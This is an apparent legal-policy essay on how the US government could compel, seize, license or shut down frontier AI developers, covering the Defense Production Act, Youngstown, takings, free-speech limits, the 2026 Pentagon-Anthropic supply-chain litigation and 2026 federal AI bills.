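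In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would unlock iPhones, and a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The government would have a stronger legal basis for compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. However, it would also face a free-speech objection that does not arise when it orders a company to supply steel.

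The third demand also poses a practical difficulty. An order for 500 ventilators can specify what a ventilator must do, but nobody knows how to specify a model that is equally capable without certain refusals. Developers do not fully understand how training for either capability or refusals affects the other. jhallard expects a company to argue that the government cannot describe the product it wants.

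The deadline passed without an order under the Act, so the threat to use it never reached a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk. The lawsuits that followed were about those measures. Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile the designation, which treats the company as a danger to national security, with the earlier threat, which treats its product as essential to national security.

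### Seizure without Congress

A priority order leaves a company with its owners. If the president wanted to take it from them, the main obstacle would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Truman had ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run the steel mills, but their managers stayed in their jobs and reported to the government. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. His role as commander in chief did not allow him to take over factories at home to supply steel for soldiers abroad.

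The government had a requisition statute at the time, Title II of the Defense Production Act, but had not used its procedure, which government lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. The case is therefore also a warning against bypassing a statute's procedure when the statute provides a suitable power.

Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI company today would probably be in the weakest position or close to it, because Congress let the requisition power in Title II of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. The government could answer that repealing an expired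 statute does not forbid seizure, but it would still need legal authority from another source.

The government could try to compel an AI company or take it over under section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which President George H. W. Bush used in 1991. The section lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Congress wrote it for factories and mines, so the government would have to convince a court that model weights are an article and that a developer's rented servers are its plant. A lawyer should know about the section, but it would be a very weak legal basis for a national AI project.

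Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law. The justices in *Youngstown* did not question that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

### What the government would have to pay

Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. When a law authorises the seizure, the owners generally lose the property and can sue only for money. A judge can order the government to return property seized without such a law, as happened with the steel mills.

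When the government takes property, it usually owes the owner fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Compensation can also cover intangible property. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the army, which had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, owed the owners for the lost value of their customer base as well as for the use of the plant. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so compensation would also cover an AI company's weights and training methods.

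Valuing such a company is very difficult. A private company's published valuation is the price of one of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. If investors put $30 billion into a company valued at $380 billion, they have bought about 8 per cent of it, and nobody has tested what the other 92 per cent would sell for. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 as $380 billion, and Fortune reported a later valuation of about $900 billion. The table shows how much a few ordinary assumptions change the price.

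| Assumption | Price |
|---|---|
| The later valuation | $900 billion |
| The later valuation plus 30 per cent, since buyers usually pay extra for control | $1,170 billion |
| The February valuation | $380 billion |
| The February valuation, but at 10 times revenue instead of 25 | $152 billion |

The revenue multiple of 25 is jhallard's figure for leading AI companies in early 2026. At a valuation of $380 billion, it implies annual revenue of about $15.2 billion. A judge who thought the multiple reflected a bubble might choose 10 instead. The highest and lowest prices in the table are about a trillion dollars apart.

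The law bases compensation on the company's value on the date of the taking, but the two sides may dispute that date. If the government issued a priority order in February, demanded a board seat in May and took full control in September, each side would argue for the date that favored it. Courts disregard changes in value that the government's own project causes, so officials could not simply lower the price by threatening the company first.

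The middle of this range, $900 billion, is about what Congress authorised for the whole military in fiscal year 2026. A single national project that bought several frontier developers would cost a multiple of that, so a bill to create one needs a section on funding.

### Control without ownership

"Soft nationalisation" is an arrangement in which the government gains a say over a company without buying all of it. It is cheaper than a takeover and usually starts with the company's consent, but its legal basis can be weak.

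The second Trump administration has bought shares in several companies, including Intel. The Defense Department took 15 per cent of the rare-earths producer MP Materials for $400 million in 2025, and announced a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's missile business in January 2026. Press (2026) concludes in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, published by Lawfare, that these purchases were probably unlawful. The White House had asked Congress for explicit authority to take such stakes. Congress did not grant it, and the department went ahead without publicly stating a legal basis.

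Press examines the two laws that officials have mentioned. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources and services. To buy shares under Title III, the department would have to argue that a company performs a service when it raises capital by selling stock to the government. Press thinks "make provision" refers to ordinary contracts. He argues that much of the requisition power in Title II would have been superfluous if Title III had already let the government acquire interests in companies. Title III also requires a finding by the president personally, notice to Congress, and, above $50 million, prior authorisation from Congress. Press found no sign that the government had met or waived these conditions.

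The other law creates a fund to strengthen defence suppliers. Congress amended the law in December 2025 to list the forms that payments may take, and buying shares is not on the list.

A government purchase of shares in a company is hard to challenge in court. The company is unlikely to sue because it wants to keep the money, and most outsiders cannot show that the purchase injured them. Press thinks competitors could sue, since they can challenge the award of a federal contract if the agency part-owns the winner. This could easily happen in AI. If the Pentagon bought shares in one frontier developer and then gave it a large contract, the losing bidders would have the motive and means to sue.

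New legislation may settle the question, but not in a way that helps the government take over an AI company. The House bill would permit stakes under the Defense Production Act only if the government's total holding stayed below 15 per cent and a fund manager first reported that the company could not raise the capital privately on reasonable terms. A frontier developer with investors competing to buy its shares would not meet the second condition. A 15 per cent stake in a company valued at $900 billion would also cost $135 billion, while the Pentagon's entire budget request for the Act in fiscal year 2027 was about $30 billion.

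A government can gain influence over a company's board without buying a large stake. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share", which lets it appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The government had leverage because the foreign buyer needed its approval. An AI developer with American owners needs no such approval, so officials would have to offer something in return, such as loan guarantees or faster permits for power plants.

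Contracts are the simplest form of soft control. An agency can ask for early access, security rules or a say in releases, and a company that wants the revenue may accept. The agency can enforce only the contract's terms, and the company can decline to renew it. As the February dispute showed, a company may also refuse terms that its competitors accept.

### Whether the capability would survive

If Congress passed a statute authorising and funding a takeover, the government would own the company's shares, model weights and leases, but it could not force the staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority power. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there could resign and immediately join a rival.

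The hardware may also belong to someone else. Developers that rent computing power from cloud companies have promised to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth in advance, and a government that took over such a developer would take on those commitments. Under priority rules, a company with a priority order must pass the priority on to its suppliers, so the government could secure the computing time it needed, but it would still have to pay for it.

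If the government classified a company's main research, foreign researchers would have to stop working on it at once, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance. Many American researchers would also have to wait for clearance before returning to their projects, and the investigation can take many months.

jhallard uses these facts to argue that a takeover would destroy what the government wanted. In his scenario, officials force a company to retrain its model. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors see a political risk and lower the valuation, so the company can no longer raise money for its computing contracts. The government rescues it, asks for board seats and brings in classified projects. At the end it controls a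 company that has fallen behind the frontier.

The scenario is invented. His best real evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages but still had not regained its place among the top American developers when he wrote in early 2026. Meta's experience suggests that a government could not simply buy a replacement team.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, depended on scarce scientists, many of them foreign-born, as a government AI project would. The government owned the sites but left much of the work to universities and companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. An AI project could likewise keep each company's managers and pay levels, and require clearances only for the staff who handle military versions. But the Manhattan Project's scientists were working against Nazi Germany,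 and most of them believed in the project. A government that had just overridden a company's objections to autonomous weapons could not count on the same support from its staff.

The scenario also assumes that rivals can still hire the people who leave. If the project took in every American frontier developer, a researcher who resigned could go abroad or change fields, but most would probably stay. jhallard himself describes how better coding models speed up work on the next model. The more research the models do, the fewer people a government needs to persuade. No government has tried to take over a frontier AI company, and neither side can cite a close precedent.

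If a takeover delayed AI development, the harm would depend on the takeover's purpose. Military planners who want the best model for cyber operations would lose a great deal if progress stalled for a year. An older, well-tested model is good enough for some military uses, as jhallard accepts. People who propose nationalisation to slow development would welcome the delay, provided the staff did not continue the work elsewhere.

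Buying an AI company would be a very expensive way to stop a training run. Courts rarely treat a safety rule as a taking when it leaves the owner with other valuable uses of the property. Congress could therefore probably ban the run without buying the company, as long as the developer could still sell its existing models.

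## Testing a measure against free speech, due process and review by courts

A court may strike down a ban on a training run even if the government owes no compensation for it. The developer can argue that the ban restricts speech, that officials imposed it without a fair procedure, or that they gave poor reasons for it. Judges apply a different test to each argument, and some tests are much harder for the government to pass than others.

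| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publication | An order or law stops someone from publishing particular information | Publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" |
| Strict scrutiny | A rule depends on what the speech says | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule affects speech but does not depend on its content | The rule is substantially related to an important interest |
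| Procedural due process | The government takes away liberty or property | It gave notice and a chance to reply, normally beforehand |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | An agency acts under most federal statutes | Its reasons fit the evidence it had at the time |

The free-speech tests apply only if the government is restricting speech, and for AI that is often unclear.

### Code, weights, answers and papers

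The nearest precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that he could not teach his own work or present it at a conference without permission. A district court agreed, and in 1999 so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel protected Snuffle's source code because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but it did not extend the protection to machine-readable object code. The ruling is not binding because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court could do so.

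In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. This has helped the government a good deal. Mark and Scher list later cases on software for unlocking copy-protected films, giving trading advice and making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether the software was speech but upheld the restrictions because of what the software did.

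Mark and Scher apply the same reasoning to the parts of an AI model. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with each other. Weights are probably not protected, in their view, because people don't discuss a trillion parameters individually and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine, much as object code does.

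This argument is persuasive for a file that sits on a company's server, but less so when a researcher publishes weights so that colleagues can study them. Research on the inner workings of models depends on such releases, and a lawyer could compare them to Snuffle, a working program that its author published to communicate. A court might also find that banning the release of the weights in effect bans the answers they would produce.

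Scholars disagree most about whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's answers. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment specialist, argues that they can be protected because the Supreme Court protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1965 it struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The readers could win whether or not the foreign authors had rights, and on this view a model's users can too, even if the model has none. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In his view, corporations can claim free speech because they are associations of people, which a model is not. David Atkinson and two colleagues object that there is no speaker, because a model intends nothing by its words.

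Mark and Scher, who cite all of these scholars, take a middle position. They expect courts to treat a model as a tool that amplifies its user's speech, as money does in a political campaign, but not as a speaker with its own rights. This approach works well for a chatbot that drafts a letter. But when an AI agent breaks into a server, the text it types is part of an action that the First Amendment does not protect.

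Research papers are the easiest case, since an academic paper on a better training method is speech in the ordinary sense. A company's research is probably protected too, though perhaps less. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's answers are speech, so Mark and Scher advise policymakers to assume strong protection and write rules that courts would still uphold.

### Secrecy and licensing

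Mark and Scher are more confident about licensing than about classifying research because courts treat a permit requirement more leniently than a ban on publication.

In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused, even though the war was still going on. The demanding test for a ban on publication comes from that case. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met the test, and he blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. This is the best precedent for scientific secrecy, but a newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

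Officials would face the same test whenever they tried to stop an AI paper. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but the harm from a more efficient training method depends on what other people later build with it, so it would be very hard to show that publication will "surely" cause a disaster. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not been shown to cause destruction. Models have since learned to find and exploit software flaws, which would help the government stop a paper that gave away a specific attack, but would help much less against a paper about training in general. Enforcement is also awkward because a trial over a leaked secret may force prosecutors to reveal more of it.

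Under a licensing system, a developer can still publish its methods and describe its model, but needs permission to release the weights or sell access. If the model counts as speech, requiring that permission is still a prior restraint. Courts accept such permits if the law includes safeguards, which they developed in cases about film censorship and parades. The law must set clear standards, and the agency must decide promptly. The applicant must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. A law that let the agency refuse a licence "in the public interest" and take as long as it liked would not meet these requirements.

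Developers would also argue that safety tests evaluate the content of a model's output. A court might well apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because that test depends on content. Intermediate scrutiny is more likely for a test of whether the model can copy itself to another server, which concerns conduct. Mark and Scher expect a real licensing system to need both kinds of test.

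The government can win even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations it had designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help the government most when the risk is biological weapons, since some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. They also suggest basing the tests on the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies, which would help show that the rule is aimed at particular dangers.

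Safety training can have side effects on answers that regulators aren't concerned with, for example by changing a model's political slant. A developer could therefore argue that a compulsory test censors speech indirectly. Mark and Scher reply that the aim is to prevent dangerous conduct, and that a better understanding of training could reduce the side effects, though that doesn't help a developer who has to pass the test now.

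The case for licensing does not extend to a general pause, because a licensing agency can approve applicants, while a pause bans everyone in advance. Mark and Scher warn that a pause comes close to the kind of ban that courts almost never allow. A pause that only stopped companies from training on large numbers of chips would be easier to defend than one that also stopped them from publishing, since the First Amendment does not cover hardware.

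Due process also requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a company's licence. A company applying for its first licence may not have this protection, because it may have only a hope of getting one. Mark and Scher advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the law doesn't specify this, a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a training run will say that its entitlement began when the run did.

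### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, was the first big test of several of these rules on an AI company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use, and the company dropped all but two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Those two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude.

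On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up the two limits. The next afternoon President Trump announced his ban on federal use of Anthropic's technology in a social media post that called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his statement would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

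The formal designations followed, dated 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
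| Where to challenge it | A federal district court (Anthropic chose San Francisco) | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The judgment in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked agencies from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

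On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation cancelled.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Anthropic won | Officials tied the penalties to its public criticism in their own words |
| No fair procedure before the penalty | Anthropic won | Officials gave it no chance to reply and showed no emergency |
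| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Anthropic won | The government conceded that no statute allowed this |
| Definition of a supply-chain risk | Anthropic won | Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract |
| Steps required by section 3252 | Anthropic won | Officials did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the wrong official assessed the risk |
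| Arbitrary and capricious decision | Anthropic won | The record was thin and contradictory, and suggested a pretext |
| Other agencies' bans on Claude | Anthropic won against nine departments and agencies | Five others had taken only interim steps, and a few had done nothing |
| Separation of powers | Anthropic lost | It did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority |

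To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. No one disputed that the penalties would deter speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the penalties took full effect.

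The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers argued that the contract terms alone had led to the designation. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and nobody had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In the memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

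A few hostile remarks would not have been enough to show retaliation. In another 2026 case, brought by a union of federal employees, the Ninth Circuit found no retaliation in an executive order that came with hostile talking points, because the order had a legitimate security purpose and the president would have issued it anyway.

Damage to a company's reputation triggers due process protection only if the government also takes away a legal right. In a 1971 case from Wisconsin, officials had posted notices naming people as excessive drinkers and forbidding anyone to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that this required a fair procedure, because the notices imposed a legal ban as well as disgrace. Anthropic had likewise lost the right to compete for government work. Lin also relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon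 had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless it has a specific need for urgency, the government must notify a company in advance, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing.

A chance to reply would have mattered in Anthropic's case because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence.

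The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, and Lin doubted that this argument was sincere. Michael was negotiating the contract while he assessed the risk, and the day after the designation he emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

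Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth repeated the statute's wording and sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The government argued that its procedural mistakes were harmless. Lin disagreed because nobody could know what Hegseth would have decided with fuller information.

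Anthropic argued that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, and this claim failed. An argument that a president has broken a statute does not count as a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing. Others who challenge a presidential order could fail for the same reasons. The loss made little difference to Anthropic, because Lin relied on other grounds to block agencies from carrying out the order.

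Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Thayer also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting the government. His concern is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin left it free to do, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

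### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had already refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to decide the case quickly. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They based the refusal on the balance of harms. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

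Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice.

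The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude was a security risk covered by the 2018 Act. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains how the majority read the definition. Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" limit the Act to people with hostile intentions. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, roughly to operate or control skilfully, and held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson replied in dissent that, on this reading, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon thinks unreasonable would be a supply-chain risk. She thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive and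 subversive acts.

The different wording of the statutes explains only part of the conflict with Lin's judgment. The word "adversary" appears only in section 3252, but the majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit on his authority, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges in Washington gave more weight than Lin did to the Pentagon's judgment about national security and to the difficulty of knowing what an AI model will do. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on security but asked for a specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

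On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

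In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies.

### Writing an order that a judge would uphold

These rulings concern a customer that punished a supplier after a public quarrel. Neither court had to decide whether a model's weights or answers are speech, or whether the government may keep a dangerous model off the market. The rulings are more useful as a guide to how officials should make such a decision.

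A retaliatory motive is the hardest flaw to fix after a measure is adopted. Frontier developers often lobby, publish essays and give interviews, so almost any of them could point to its recent criticism of the government as evidence of retaliation. A rule for every developer above a threshold is therefore safer than an order that names one company. If an agency must name a company, it should exclude officials who have quarrelled with that company from the decision and should not announce the result before completing the assessment.

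The evidence should come from tests of the model, and the agency should let the developer's engineers check the technical claims. In a short meeting, someone at Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models. The agency should also settle on its reasons before it acts, because judges notice when lawyers defend an order by citing a different danger from the one officials first described.

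An agency can sometimes act before giving notice, for example when a developer is about to publish model weights that nobody could recall. The agency would have a harder time claiming an emergency over a model that has been on sale for six months. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic immediately because of urgency, but the full court may reconsider that point, among others. A statute could avoid the dispute by giving a developer 48 hours to reply in writing. If an agency gets only the procedure wrong, a court may let the measure stand while the agency redoes the procedure, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing.

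Officials should discuss less intrusive options in the record even where no statute requires it. For a model that can write cyberattacks, they could consider filtering that capability, checking users' identities, or limiting access to vetted customers, and explain why each would fall short. This discussion would also help the government show that a rule is narrowly tailored if a court treats the model as speech.

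A regulator would prefer the reasoning of the majority in Washington, which did not require proof that the company meant any harm. But those judges were deferring to the military about its own purchases. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and an agency that took a model away from the public could not count on the same deference.

Congress could try to bar judicial review entirely. Section 3252 bars it when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but an analysis in Lawfare found several ways around that clause. The government ultimately filed its whole record on the public docket, and Lin decided the case.

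## Writing a new federal law to approve or shut down models

Congress could settle many of these disputes in advance by passing a statute. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a judge blocked the president's ban on Claude within a month. Officials could hardly run a permanent licensing system through such short-lived measures. Lawmakers spent much of 2026 on bills that would let the government stop a model, but had passed none by early December.

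### Why an old statute is unlikely to be enough

The major questions doctrine is the main obstacle to licensing AI under an existing law. The Supreme Court applies it when an agency bases a claim to vast new power on general or little-used wording in a law. In 2021, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned most evictions during the coronavirus pandemic. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures against the spread of disease and gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples. The Court ended the ban because Congress had not clearly given a health agency so much power over landlords. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a provision about the "best system of emission reduction" to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

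In major questions cases, the Supreme Court considers how much money is at stake, whether the agency has claimed the power before, whether it has relevant expertise, and whether Congress has declined to pass similar measures. Most of these factors would weigh against a licensing scheme for frontier AI. The companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, no agency has claimed a general power to license their models, and Congress has considered many AI bills without enacting one. The Court has cited failed bills in several of these cases, although they are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

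The doctrine is less of a threat to narrow measures. An order that cuts off one foreign customer does not decide a question of vast economic importance, so a judge might treat it as routine.

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That makes it harder for an agency to stretch a decades-old law to cover frontier models.

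The ruling still allows Congress to expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or to use a word such as "reasonable" that leaves the agency some discretion. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave proper reasons. Drafters should therefore state which terms the agency may define. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), one of the July bills, does this by directing a new under secretary of commerce to set criteria for when a change to a model is substantial.

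### What the tariff ruling changes

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which also underlies many sanctions. The Court held that the president's power under the statute to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property does not include a power to tax imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

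The ruling makes only a modest difference to AI proposals. IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit certain transactions involving foreigners, so an order to stop selling a model abroad would have more support in the law's text than the tariffs did. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that a general emergency law grants an important power it does not mention, such as the power to license training runs in the United States.

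The case also shows that an unlawful measure can stay in force for months while it is challenged in court. The company sued in April 2025, and the tariffs remained in force until the decision ten months later. A six-month pause in AI development could end before a similar challenge was decided.

### How much Congress can hand over

Congress cannot give an agency unlimited power to make law. It must supply what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has applied this requirement leniently, striking down two statutes under it in 1935 and none since. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet services through charges on telecoms companies. The Court accepted a private company's role in calculating the charges because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

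The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether the developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is vague, but the Court has upheld vaguer ones, including one that let regulators grant broadcasting licences in the "public interest". An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the secretary can stop the model. A bill that let auditors stop a model themselves would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

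The three dissenters in the 2025 case wanted a stricter limit on delegation, and their position may gain votes. A drafter can prepare for this with little effort by listing the factors the agency must consider.

### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft would write the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the state laws it would override.

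The draft relied on published safety plans and outside audits. In July, its two sponsors replaced it with the shorter FRONTIER Act, which adds an emergency power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill with a shutdown power, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls the FRONTIER Act's power "a unique provision".

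Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill but had not published it by late September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
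|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Outside auditors check developers; no official has an emergency power to stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Commerce could demand proof of safety; who could block a release is unclear |
| Trigger | Revenue above $500 million | "Imminent catastrophic risk" from a model above 10^26 operations | A "covered incident" involving a system whose computing cost over $100 million | A model judged unsafe |
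| Standard | Compliance with safety and audit duties | Written finding, though a first order needs only a preliminary one | Proof that the incident has happened; a proportionate response | Reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Remedy | Audits every six months; fines of up to $1 million a day per violation | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Anything from suspending accounts to shutdown | Block a release |
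| Time limit | No emergency orders | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | Not published |
| Court review | Lawsuits over penalties | Little before a final order; then the federal district court in Washington | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | Federal court |
| Status | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9925, sent to committee on 23 July | H.R. 9917, in committee | Talks stalled in September |

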